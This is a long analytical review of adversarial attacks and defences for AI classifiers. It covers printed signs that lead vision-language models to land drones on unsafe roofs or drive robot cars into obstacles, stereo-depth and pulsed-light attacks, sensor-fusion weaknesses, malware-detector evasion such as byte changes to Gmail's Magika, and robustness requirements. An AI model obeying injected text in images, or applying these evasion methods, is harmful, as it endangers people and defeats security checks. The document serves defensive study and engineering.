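| Choosing a safe roof for a drone to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Identifying a police car from a drone | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Deciding what a car should do | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

Without a sign, InternVL already chose the wrong driving action for a third of the images, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points to its error rate. GPT-4o made almost no such errors without a sign but was much easier to mislead with one, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading of text.

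They then tested the landing task in AirSim, a flight simulator, where the model's answer determined where the drone went. Without the attack, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With a sign reading "Safe to land" on a roof strewn with debris, it went to that roof in 92% of runs, even though the view and the light kept changing.

The physical test used a small robot car indoors, with a second robot blocking its way, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o wrongly output the command to proceed 4.3% of the time without a sign, 87.8% with a printed sign on the other robot, and 92.5% with the sign to one side. The corresponding rates for InternVL were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. These rates seem to count the models' commands for photographs from the car's camera, not collisions.

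Burbano and colleagues did not test a production vehicle, and both models are well behind current ones, so the rates may not carry over. The way GPT-4o failed is likely to matter for longer than the rates. Its written explanation mentioned the obstacle and the danger of a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to go. A better camera would not have helped, because the model had already recognised the obstacle.

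Ignoring text would stop this attack, but a car has to read road signs and obey people holding up signs at roadworks. Burbano and colleagues have suggested, but not tested, filters, further training and perhaps an extension of the existing certificates for patches.

### Misjudged distances

An attack can also change how far away an object seems to be while leaving every label correct. Some vehicles and drones measure distance with a stereo camera, a pair of cameras side by side. The software finds the same point in both images and calculates its distance from how far it shifts between them, since nearby objects shift more.

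A repeating pattern, such as stripes, makes this step unreliable because each stripe looks like the next. Suppose a surface 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between the two images, and its stripes repeat every 10 pixels. Shifts of 20 and 40 pixels then match almost equally well. Since distance is inversely proportional to shift, the software may place the surface at 15 metres or at 7.5.

*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a September news release from the University of Florida, describes work by Sara Rampazzi's team with two Japanese universities. The team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of the patterned vehicle to be close enough to trigger a response such as braking, though it was farther away. The team tested this weakness on several sensors,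 conventional algorithms and AI models. It tested its defences in simulation and on a real vehicle at the university's test facility. The release gives no success rates and does not identify the vehicle as a production model.

A striped fence can cause the same error even without an attack, so the defences address the matching step itself. For conventional algorithms, the team added a check that recognises repeated patterns and keeps the software from choosing a wrong match. It also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns.

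Stripes alone do not always work. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that simple repetition inside a small patch had almost no effect: a surface 7 metres away was estimated to be 7.1 metres away. The researchers then optimised the spacing. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) instead covers an object with a camouflage texture that blends it into the background from many viewpoints. The researchers tested the texture in simulation and on images from real stereo cameras. A full driving-software stack run on the attacked input missed obstacles and planned faulty paths. Making an obstacle vanish could cause a collision, while an attack that makes it seem too close causes needless braking.

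### Pulsed light

In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) interfered with the image before any model received it. To capture scenes with both bright and dark areas, many cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them, a technique called high dynamic range (HDR). Merging works properly only if the light stays steady. A pulsing lamp adds different amounts of light to different exposures, so the merged picture may come out too dark, too bright or partly obscured.

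The team used a simulator, seven cameras on a test bench and a driver-assistance device in a parked car. On the bench, 50% of an iPhone 16 Pro's frames and 33.7% of a home security camera's were at least 80% darker than under a steady light of matched brightness. Three of the other cameras showed no severe darkening. However, 27% of frames from a camera not using HDR also lost at least half their brightness, so HDR merging cannot account for the whole effect.

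The device in the car was a comma 3X, which runs the open-source driving software OpenPilot. When a traffic cone was in view and the lamp was not pulsing, the device's screen showed a red, blocked path. When the lamp pulsed three metres in front of the camera, the screen showed no path, and the area around the cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian instead became brighter, amid glare. Domeke and colleagues did not observe the software's internal decisions, and the car never moved, so nobody knows whether OpenPilot would have braked, continued or handed control to the driver.

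The conditions also limit the danger to moving cars. In the simulator, the effect was strong only at night and fell sharply beyond about 10 metres, a distance a car at 30 mph covers in three-quarters of a second. A fixed security camera or a stationary vehicle is an easier target than a moving car.

Domeke and colleagues also tested a defence that discards an exposure whose brightness doesn't fit that of the others. It caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 simulated cases and cut the median error in brightness from 60% to 13%. But they corrupted only the longest of three exposures each time, and an attacker could corrupt the others.

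### Other sensors, tracking and fallback manoeuvres

Manufacturers can reply that a vehicle does not depend on one camera but combines readings from several sensors, which is called sensor fusion. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar does so with laser pulses. Both look like good safeguards because a sticker or a printed command should not affect them.

Experiments show that fusion models can fail to use this advantage. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five published models that combine camera and radar data. The tests used recorded drives from a public dataset, not a moving vehicle, and corrupted one sensor's data at a time. Strong vertical motion blur in the camera images lowered the standard detection score by about 25% for both object-detection models. In one of the three distance-estimation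 models, it raised the average error fivefold, from 2.04 to 10.42, although the radar data were intact.

Corrupting the radar had far less effect. Removing 70% of the radar points raised the same model's error only from 2.04 to 2.09. Zhou and colleagues explain that the models rely mainly on the camera and use radar as a supplement, so the small increase doesn't show that the models are robust. Radar that contributes so little also can't do much to correct the camera.

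The attacks in this study were simple distortions, such as blur and an extra lens, and were not tailored to the models. Dirt on a camera could cause similar damage. The results therefore suggest a general weakness in how these models combine sensors, and a tailored attack might do more damage. The results do not show that a whole vehicle would fail, since Zhou and colleagues did not include planning or braking in their tests.

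Models that combine camera and lidar data can also be attacked through just one of the sensors. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes using printed patches to attack camera-lidar models through the camera alone, even though lidar provides most of the information about distance. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton and colleagues (2021) attacked through the lidar instead, adding a few tens of false points in line with real objects so that the points seemed consistent with the camera's view. The attack compromised all five fusion models they tested and required no knowledge of how the models worked.

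Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that only a few examined sensor fusion. In their simulation, a coordinated attack with an infrared laser and false lidar signals created phantom objects that the fusion software accepted. They conclude that attackers exploit the redundancy meant to provide safety, but a digital simulation is not enough to support that conclusion. Aiming two devices at a moving car is much harder than putting a sticker on a sign, so fusion may still deter many attackers even if it doesn't stop a determined one.

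How much the other sensor helps depends largely on whether it can overrule the model or only feeds data into it. Burbano and colleagues' experiment did not include a separate radar-based brake, which could have stopped their robot car in front of the obstacle regardless of the sign. Zhou and colleagues recommend that vehicles estimate each sensor's reliability, check the sensors against each other and stop relying on any that has degraded badly.

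For some tasks, no second sensor can check the camera. Domeke and colleagues point out that radar and lidar may not recover the wording of a sign, the colour of a traffic light or the position of lane markings. A map can help with permanent signs and lanes, but not with a temporary speed limit or the current state of a light.

Tracking helps against some errors and worsens others, as the cars on the roof showed, and the same is true of fallback manoeuvres. Slowing down or stopping is a sensible response to a missing sign or a failed camera, but an attacker who makes an obstacle seem too close may want the vehicle to do exactly that. If a car stops whenever its sensor readings conflict, an attacker can stop it by causing a conflict. Rampazzi warns that an unexpected hard brake endangers the vehicles behind.

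Attackers can sometimes manipulate a system's fallback procedure. In a simulation by Burbano and colleagues, a drone was already making an emergency landing when the sign diverted it to the wrong roof.

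## Malware detectors and other security classifiers

Malware writers gain by evading detectors, so developers of security classifiers can assume they will face attackers. The developers are still uncertain what those attackers can change and how much they must give up to stop them.

With malware, it is also hard to tell an attack from distribution shift, because malware authors keep rewriting their programs, partly to avoid detection. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos et al., 2026) tracked seven detectors of malicious Android apps over time, using F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The detectors averaged 80.4 in the first month after training but only 26.7 over three years, even though the researchers did not attack them.

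Most of the detectors in this section use static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Software extracts a list of features from the file, such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls, and the classifier receives only that list.

### Why a small ε fits malware badly

Image researchers keep the perturbation budget small so that the true label stays the same and a person doesn't notice the change. Nasr and colleagues point out that neither reason applies to malware. A file is malicious if it does harm when it runs, whatever its bytes look like, and 1,000 changed bytes can be just as inconspicuous as 10.

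*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) contrasts malware with a fraudulent email that carries a bank's logo. The customer has to recognise the logo, and a large alteration would spoil the fraud, so it makes some sense to consider only small changes. That reason doesn't apply to malware, because nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program.

Nasr and colleagues still count changed bytes as a rough measure of difficulty and a way to compare defences. This is reasonable if the count isn't treated as a limit on the attacker, who can usually change more bytes but must keep the program working.

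### Changes that leave a working program

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes a limit on attacks against malware detectors. A detector turns a program z into a list of numerical features, x = φ(z). There is usually no way to work back from a chosen list to a program, so the attacker has to alter the program itself and see which features result.

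Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs such an attack to state four constraints:

1. Which alterations are available. For example, the attacker may be able to add code but not remove any.
2. What the program must still do. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers have to rely on a set of tests.
3. How plausible the result must look to a person who inspects it.
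4. Which automatic cleaning steps the alteration must survive, such as the removal of code that never runs.

These constraints expose weak attacks. One earlier method only added entries to an app's list of declared features, and Pierazzi and colleagues note that a check for unused permissions could remove them.

The constraints also make attacks harder to aim. Suppose the attacker wants the program to contain a call to a certain system function. The call needs valid parameters, and the program must import whatever the function depends on, which adds further features. If T is the alteration, δ the change the attacker wanted and η these side effects, the detector receives:

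φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

The side effects can raise or lower the program's score, and the attacker generally can't calculate them in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack using a real program can exist only if an attack also exists among the lists of numbers that represent programs and satisfy the constraints. A defender who shows that no permitted change to these numbers evades the detector has therefore ruled out attacks using real programs too, provided the permitted changes include everything a real alteration could do. Some successful changes to the numbers may not correspond to any working program, so tests that alter only the numbers can overstate the danger.

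Working attacks are nevertheless possible. Pierazzi and colleagues used a collection of 170,000 Android apps and automatically transplanted code from harmless apps into malicious ones. The altered apps evaded Drebin, a well-known detector, and a hardened version of it. Each took a few minutes on average to produce. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector.

### Gmail's file router

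Running the most thorough malware scanners on every email attachment would be too slow and expensive. Gmail therefore checks each file for known signs of malware, identifies its type and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type. Magika, a neural network that reads 1,536 bytes from each file, is one of the programs that identify the type. Magika does not classify files as malicious or safe, but if it misidentifies the type of a malicious PDF, the PDF may go to a scanner that can't detect the malware.

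Nasr and colleagues attacked Magika with full knowledge of its parameters, which Google had published. Changing 5 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of files when the altered files didn't have to open. Keeping the files valid made the attack only a little harder, with 13 bytes needed to reach 90% on each of seven common file types.

The 90% figure measures how often Magika made mistakes, not how often malware would reach an inbox, since an attacker must also get past Gmail's other checks. Nasr and colleagues showed that this was possible by sending one malicious PDF to their own account, with Google's permission.

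As a defence, adversarial training on files with up to 10 changed bytes lowered clean accuracy from 99% to 97%, and training with 15 lowered it to below 90%. Attacks still succeeded almost every time once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had allowed for. When the parameters of a retrained model were kept secret, a transfer attack that changed 10 bytes and used one substitute model worked only 35% of the time, but training more substitutes restored most of the attack's lost success rate.

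Google's deployed defence scrambles the bytes with a secret key before they reach the model, using a single round of the standard encryption method AES. Without the key, an attacker can't train a close copy of the model. In a test by Nasr and colleagues, an attacker with 512 substitute models had to change 50 bytes to succeed just 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. More rounds would hide more from the attacker, but they significantly lowered the model's accuracy.

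The 90% success rate before the defence is for an attacker who knew the parameters, whereas the 20% rate after it is for a different attacker, who knew neither the parameters nor the key. Nasr and colleagues accept that an attacker with full access, or one able to make a very large number of queries, could still defeat the new version. The defence therefore relies on secrecy, like much of computer security, although replacing a leaked key here would mean training a new model.

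Nasr and colleagues defend this as ordinary security engineering. They propose that a component need only be robust enough that it is no longer the weakest link, because researchers have failed for over a decade to eliminate adversarial examples. I think this is a better aim than a high score on one model, because an attacker who finds the router hard to fool will try something else. But showing that Magika is no longer the weakest link would require measuring how hard it is to fool the specialised scanners, which Nasr and colleagues did not do. The answer could also change whenever Google updates any part of the system.

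### The cost of false alarms

Losing two percentage points of accuracy can be a serious problem for a mail service because it handles so many files. Suppose it scans 10 million harmless files a day. A defence that raises the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.5% would increase daily false alarms from 10,000 to 50,000. If an analyst needed five minutes to review each one, the service would need over 400 more people working eight-hour days. If it blocked the files automatically, 40,000 more legitimate attachments would fail to arrive each day.

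Missing less malware usually means accepting more false alarms, because both depend on how suspicious a file must look before the detector raises an alarm. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, give two such settings for EMBER, a public detector of Windows malware. It caught 92.99% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and 98.2% at a rate of 1%. If the imaginary mail service also received 10,000 malicious files a day, the results would be:

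| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Malware caught | Malware missed | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9,299 | 701 | 48% |
| 1% | 100,000 | 9,820 | 180 | 9% |

Catching 521 more malicious files would cause 90,000 more false alarms. An attack success rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that called every file malware would be impossible to evade but useless.

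The rate at which a detector misses unaltered malware also matters. Košťál and Jureček report that automatically altered files evaded a version of EMBER 98.35% of the time in one collection and 92.20% in another. But that version had caught only 42.1% and 73.4% of the original files in the two source collections, so it already missed more than half of the unaltered malware in the first.

### Training on altered programs

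Adversarial training for malware works as it does for images, except that the altered training examples should be programs that someone could build. McFadden and colleagues used pieces of code from harmless apps, with a record of how each piece changes the features. In each of 15 rounds, an attacking program learned to evade the current detector by adding these pieces. The researchers then added the evasive examples to the training data and retrained the detector.

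Before this training, white-box attacks succeeded almost every time. Afterwards, the new attack succeeded 9.9% of the time on average, and the older attack by Pierazzi and colleagues 16.3% of the time. The average F1 in the first month fell from 80.4 to 74.8, but the drop varied greatly between detectors. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost 1.5 points, and neither attack then succeeded against it more than 4% of the time. SecSVM lost 17.9 points.

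The protection depended on the attacker using code pieces the detectors had seen in training. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors with only half of the code pieces. The new attack succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to that half, but 91.3% of the time when it could use all of them. A real attacker can collect code from any harmless app, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

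Monthly retraining on both new malware and altered versions of it may help. It kept the new attack's success rate below 1% over three years, with almost no loss of F1 compared with ordinary monthly retraining. However, the attacking program had learned its methods from the original detector and did not adapt as the detector changed. Retraining can also make a detector easier to evade if the labels are wrong. Košťál and Jureček found that mislabelled altered files making up 0.5% of the training data raised the evasion rate from 26.1% to 92.8%.

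F1 combines missed malware and false alarms into one score, so a drop in F1 does not show how much each contributed. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, report the two separately for several Android detectors. Their attack changes an app's list of features, and the mapping from the changed features back to a real app is only approximate, so its success rates may be too high.

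| Detector | Malware missed, no attack | False alarms, no attack | Attack success, up to 10 features changed | Attack success, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.13% | 3.13% | 94.75% | 100% |
| Adversarial training with one kind of attack | 1.13% | 6.45% | 51.35% | 99.45% |
| Adversarial training with several kinds | 0.77% | 9.61% | 23.32% | 96.62% |
| Adversarial training plus a second model that looks for altered apps | 0.81% | 10.43% | 36.34% | 94.56% |

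At 10 million harmless files a day, the last detector would raise about 730,000 more false alarms than the undefended one. Some of this increase may come from the choice of threshold, since the defended detectors also missed less malware, as they would if their thresholds were set to flag more files. A fairer test would set all four detectors to the same false-alarm rate and compare how much malware they caught. Even the undefended detector's false-alarm rate of 3.13% is far too high for a large mail service.

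### Detectors that ignore reassuring evidence

Adversarial training tries to anticipate the attacker's additions. A monotone detector makes them useless, because its score can only stay the same or rise when someone adds content. If S is a program's set of features and A is anything the attacker adds, the detector f satisfies:

f(S with A added) ≥ f(S)

An example shows the benefit and the drawback of a monotone detector. Suppose an ordinary detector adds 3 points if an app reads text messages, adds 3 if it installs other apps, and subtracts 1 for each feature typical of harmless apps. It raises an alarm at 3 points or more. The monotone version does not subtract points for harmless features.

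| App | Ordinary score | Monotone score |
|---|---|---|
| Malware that reads messages and installs apps | 6 | 6 |
| The same malware with four harmless features added | 2 | 6 |
| Malware that only reads messages | 3 | 3 |
| Harmless messaging app with two harmless features | 1 | 3 |

The monotone detector catches the altered malware that the ordinary detector misses. But it gives the messaging app the same score as the malware that only reads messages, so it flags both or neither, wherever the developer sets the threshold.

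*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) applied monotone detectors to records of what a program does while it runs, so that further activity could never make the program look safer. Early results for monotone detectors varied with the data. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports monotone detectors with an average accuracy of 99% and a false-alarm rate under 2% on a small collection of PDFs. It also cites an earlier monotone detector that caught only 62% of malware in a collection of over 1.1 million programs.

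The features have to be monotone too. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of a feature that measures the proportion of a certain character in a file's text. Adding other text lowers the proportion, so an attacker can reduce the feature's value without removing anything. They tested detectors on 200 malicious files with eight automated attacks. A monotone detector that used EMBER's standard features, which include such proportions, withstood the attacks on only 73.5% of the files.

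Gimenez and colleagues then chose 40 features that are difficult to reduce, and no attack succeeded against the monotone detectors that used them. For one type of model, however, the chance that a malicious file scored higher than a harmless one fell from 92.3% to 76.2%. The ordinary version of that model, with the same 40 features, already withstood the attacks on 99% of the files. In this test, the guarantee made detection much worse and stopped very few additional attacks, though the difference in robustness might have been larger against a stronger attacker.

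A less demanding method was to discard every feature that known attacks had reduced. A random forest trained on the remaining features scored 95.2% on the same measure, compared with 96.2% with all the features, and none of the attacks succeeded against it. The method does not guarantee protection against new attacks.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one after suitable processing of its features. This shows that monotone designs do not exclude any good solution, but it does not help anyone find one, because the processing could consist of calculating the robust detector's own score.

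The best recent attempt to reduce this drawback is MalSets, a monotone detector of Android malware presented in *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026). MalSets reads every feature in an app as text, including features that did not exist when it was trained. For each of 200 internal measurements, it keeps only the highest value that any feature produces, then adds up these values with weights that are never negative. Adding harmless features to a malicious app therefore cannot lower its score.

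A monotone detector benefits from using every feature because it cannot separate malware from a harmless app that has all the same features and more. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affected 32% of malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, but 3% when it used them all.

Researchers trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them monthly and tested them over 30 months. Five attack methods could each add as many as 100 pieces of code to a malicious app, but none made MalSets, a monotone detector, miss malware it had caught before. A white-box attack succeeded at least 95.7% of the time against all but one of the ordinary detectors in the comparison. MalSets had an F1 of 38.4, a fifth lower than the 48.1 of its ordinary counterpart. Three monotone versions of older designs had F1 scores 22.8%, 37.2% and 64.9% lower than their ordinary counterparts.

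Whether that fifth is worth giving up depends on how many malware authors attack the detector. When every malicious app contained harmless additions and the monthly updates included these altered apps, the ordinary version's F1 fell to 36.7 against one attacker and 30.3 against a more persistent one, while MalSets stayed at 38.4. If only a small share of malware contained such additions, the ordinary version would probably do better overall.

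The guarantee covers only additions. It does not apply to an attacker who removes or disguises the features that make a program look malicious, and Herzog and colleagues tested neither kind of attack. It also does not prevent someone from corrupting the training data.

### Certified detectors

The proof for a monotone detector covers additions of any size, while the proofs for most other certified detectors cover any kind of change up to a stated distance, as in image research. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a distance-based detector for Windows programs. It makes 50 copies of a program's feature list, randomly blanks out groups of features in each copy and adds random noise to some of the rest. It then classifies every copy and takes the majority result. A larger majority gives a greater certified distance.

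The defence did not reduce the detector's accuracy on unaltered files. The defended detector missed 0.13% of malware, compared with 0.23% for the undefended version, and the published figures imply that both raised false alarms on about 0.3% of harmless files. In a second model, which reads raw bytes, the defence raised the share of missed malware from 0.74% to 2.89% but lowered the false alarm rate from just under 2% to about 0.5%.

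The evidence of resistance to attack is weak. Giri and colleagues ran malicious programs through a tool that rewrites their code without changing what they do. The defended detector caught 99.86% of the results, but the undefended one caught 99.80%, so the rewriting had hardly challenged either. The defence made a large difference only when the researchers added heavy random noise to the features, whereas an attacker would choose the changes. With 40% of the feature groups affected, the undefended detector missed 13% of malware and the defended one missed 0.4%.

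The certified distance is also hard to relate to anything an attacker does. In an example from Giri and colleagues, 90 votes out of 100 give a certified radius of 0.23. If a feature counts imported functions, adding one function changes it by 1, over four times the radius, unless the designer has rescaled the counts. The formula for the radius may not guarantee even this small distance, because it comes from a method that adds noise to every input number, whereas Giri and colleagues add noise to only some.

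A certificate is more useful if it describes a change an attacker can make to the file. Giri and colleagues cite earlier detectors that certify resistance to attackers who overwrite a patch of bytes or append new ones. These guarantees still have size limits, but a developer can tell which altered files they cover.

### Spam and phishing

The trick of adding harmless content predates its use in malware. Herzog and colleagues trace it to research from over twenty years ago, in which adding a few "good words" typical of legitimate email got spam past a filter. Such filters add up evidence for and against a message, so they share the weakness of the ordinary malware detector in the example above. Herzog and colleagues also cite an attack that added features common on harmless pages to evade the phishing detector that Google's Chrome browser used at the time.

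Spam and phishing pages have to persuade a person, so the attacker has less freedom than a malware author. Words added to make spam look legitimate must not bury the sales pitch, and a phishing page must still look like the bank's. A monotone filter would make such additions useless, but it would raise some more false alarms because it would also have to ignore real signs that a message is legitimate.

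A phisher can delete the bank's logo from a phishing page, as in the tests by Ji, Lee and colleagues. The developer of a phishing detector would therefore have to find evidence that the phisher can't delete without ruining the page, such as the form that asks for a password.

### Which lessons carry over from images

Testing a defence with attacks designed specifically for it is as important for malware detectors as for image classifiers. In earlier tests of the detector in the last row of Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's table, none of 15 attacks succeeded more than 16.55% of the time, even with no limit on the number of changes. Their new attack succeeded 94.56% of the time. Many failed attacks are therefore weak evidence of robustness if none of them was suited to the defence.

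Adversarial training for both vision and malware classifiers depends on which changes the trainer included. Researchers can describe changes to images with a distance and a budget, but for malware they have to list the things an attacker can do to a program, and someone has to keep that list up to date.

Transfer attacks also work against malware detectors, but attackers can do better by querying the target. McFadden and colleagues tested 1,764 pairings of a substitute detector with a target, many of which differed in design, features or training period. Apps altered to fool the substitute also fooled the target 43.3% of the time. When the attacking program could adjust each app after seeing the target's verdict, it succeeded 78.8% of the time within 20 queries, even though the verdict was only "malware" or "harmless", without a score. A mail service can make these queries slower or more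 conspicuous, but a company whose antivirus software runs on customers' computers has much less control, because an attacker can install a copy and test files on it in private.

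## What a robustness requirement has to specify

The requirement "the system shall be robust" is untestable because it does not specify which inputs count or how many errors are acceptable. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) quote an international standard that defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no classifier can do. They ask instead for requirements that evidence can show to be met or not met.

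Whether a classifier meets a robustness requirement can depend on details that a vague requirement leaves out. For example, the malware detectors that McFadden and colleagues retrained would meet a 10% limit on successful attacks if the attacker used only pieces of code from the detectors' training, but would fail it by a wide margin if the attacker could also use others.

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, reviewed 74 studies and surveyed 128 practitioners. They conclude that a claim of robustness has to name the thing assessed, the behaviour expected of it, the conditions and the pass mark. They also want auditors to know who is responsible for decisions about risk and what will prompt a new assessment. For a classifier that someone may attack, a testable requirement needs nine parts:

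1. The function the classifier performs and the harm an error could cause.
2. The operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work.
3. The threat model.
4. The level at which testers measure, which may be the model alone or the whole system.
5. The metric, or what the testers count.
6. The threshold that the system has to meet.
7. The statistical confidence that the evidence has to reach.
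8. The response if the system misses the threshold.
9. The events that trigger a new test.

### From a hazard to a number

Safety engineers begin with the harm and work back to the classifier. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method for doing this with components that learn from data. Engineers first work out how the whole system could cause harm and what the component could contribute. Next, they give the component a requirement in ordinary terms, such as detecting pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. They then translate it into something a developer can measure, such as how tightly the model's box must fit around each pedestrian. They use expert review or simulation to check that the translation has kept the original intent, and people independent of the developers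 test the finished model.

A robustness requirement should start from the harm an error could cause, because some errors are much worse than others. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than misreading it as 30 mph, though an accuracy score counts the two errors equally.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use a stop-sign detector as an example. They suggest asking how many signs a careful and competent driver would miss in 1,000 miles, then dividing by the number of signs on such a journey to get a miss rate per sign. The distance at which the car must see the sign depends on its speed and brakes. A car that slows by 3 metres per second every second needs about 30 metres to stop from 30 mph and 67 metres from 45 mph. The detector in the example must find a stop sign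 in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a false one in under 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The effect of these numbers on safety depends on how the rest of the car uses detections. At 30 frames a second, a false-detection rate of 1% produces 18 false stop signs a minute. A car that waits for several detections can ignore most of them, but a car that stores a sign after a single detection cannot. Three of the cars in Wang and colleagues' tests appeared to store signs this way. If testers pool the frames from many signs, a detector could also meet the 95% figure while missing one sign in 20 completely, which is the kind of failure a successful sticker causes.

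Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, follow the chain further for a car's lane-keeping system. They start from a limit of one dangerous departure in 100 million hours and derive a limit on sideways error of 0.66 metres, which the system may exceed for no more than 143 frames in a row. They end with requirements on the model, including a classification accuracy of at least 88.9%.

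The last step is weak. When they allowed for errors that persist from frame to frame, they calculated that they needed 97.3%, then relaxed this to 88.9% because of other safeguards and test results. They also accept that probabilities can't account for systematic failures, which a particular input triggers every time, so developers have to eliminate them. A sticker that works on every approach causes such a failure, so resistance to attack needs its own requirement.

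### Operating conditions and attackers

AMLAS asks for separate requirements on performance and robustness. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) argues for combining them in one sentence that states the performance and then the exact conditions in which it must hold. A pedestrian detector, for example, would have to find people near a crossing from 50 metres away under every condition on a numbered list.

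To build the list, experts start with known causes of poor camera images, such as scratched lenses and low light. They give each cause a few possible states and remove impossible combinations. In the paper's example, this produces five grids, one for each family of causes, with 252 rows in total. Combining one row from each grid in every possible way would give about 81 million conditions, so developers would have to decide which combinations matter most. The paper leaves that problem to future work and does not test the method on a real detector.

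Such a grid describes attackers poorly. It lists "Malicious Attacks" as a cause that is either true or false, but "true" could mean anything from a sticker on a sign to a laser aimed at the camera. Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example covers rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and partly hidden signs, but not attackers. The template for lane-keeping requirements has no place for them either.

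A robustness requirement has to specify a threat model. The threat model need not measure changes by L-infinity or L2. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) lets the developer choose a measure that suits the task. For stickers on a sign, the measure could be the share of the sign they cover. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), success rates are not comparable if the attackers had different aims or abilities.

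A developer may leave attackers out of a robustness requirement, but then has to defend the decision. Schnitzer and colleagues did this for a driverless regional train whose model finds the track in camera images. According to the project's risk analysis, it was very unlikely that anyone would make adversarial examples for the train. Schnitzer and colleagues added that researchers still dispute whether testing and hardening a model against such examples is worthwhile. Their method requires a team with expertise in safety, AI and railways to approve the argument.

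A written exclusion is better than silence because a reviewer can challenge it. The first reason would be enough if the risk analysis supported it, although Schnitzer and colleagues give no figures. The second reason is a doubt about the remedy, which doesn't make an attack less likely. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend reassessing whenever attacks change, and developers should reopen exclusions then too.

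### What testing can show

Suppose a system fails on a share p of its inputs. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without failing is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and a single failure raises the bound to about 1.6 in a million. Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects that did not appear in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that seeing no cases does not prove that a treatment never causes the effect.

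The tests have to be independent. A camera records three million frames in 28 hours, but successive frames of one sign largely repeat the same test. A fleet of 100 cars, each passing 20 stop signs a day, would take over four years to make three million separate approaches.

The bound also holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, so it does not cover inputs that an attacker chooses. If none of the signs on the test routes carried an adversarial sticker, three million successes provide no evidence about how the car would read a sign that did.

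Testers can attack the system themselves, but a failed attack doesn't show that other attacks would fail. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, lists assumptions that researchers rely on without checking. One is that a system is safe if it withstands a fixed set of attacks, and another is that average robustness approximates the worst case. The Android malware detector withstood 15 attacks before Jafari and Shameli-Sendi defeated it with a new one, which is a good reason to doubt the first assumption.

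The 3/n rule can still bound how often one particular altered sign, made by a test team, fools the car. If the car approaches the sign 60 independent times without misreading it, the rate is below 5%, with 95% confidence. A better designer might make a sticker that fools the car more often, so the requirement should also specify how much effort the team must put into finding attacks: what equipment, access and time it gets, and that it must adapt its attacks to the defence.

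### A requirement for a stop-sign recogniser

| Part | Requirement (every number is illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Function and harm | Recognise each stop sign that applies to the car, so that the car does not enter a junction without stopping |
| Operational design domain | Roads with limits up to 30 mph, by day or night, with visibility of at least 100 metres |
| Threat model | The attacker wants the car to miss the sign and can cover up to 20% of it with stickers, but drivers must still be able to read it. The attacker has no access to a car of this model |
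| Level | The whole car, including its tracking software and map |
| Metric | The share of approaches on which the car has not registered the sign by 40 metres before the stop line |
| Threshold | Unaltered signs: below 1 in 10,000. Each altered sign: below 5% |
| Confidence | 95% for each threshold, after an independent team has spent 30 days designing altered signs |
| Response | The developer does not release the car. If the fault appears after release, cars slow down at every junction on the map until the developer fixes it |
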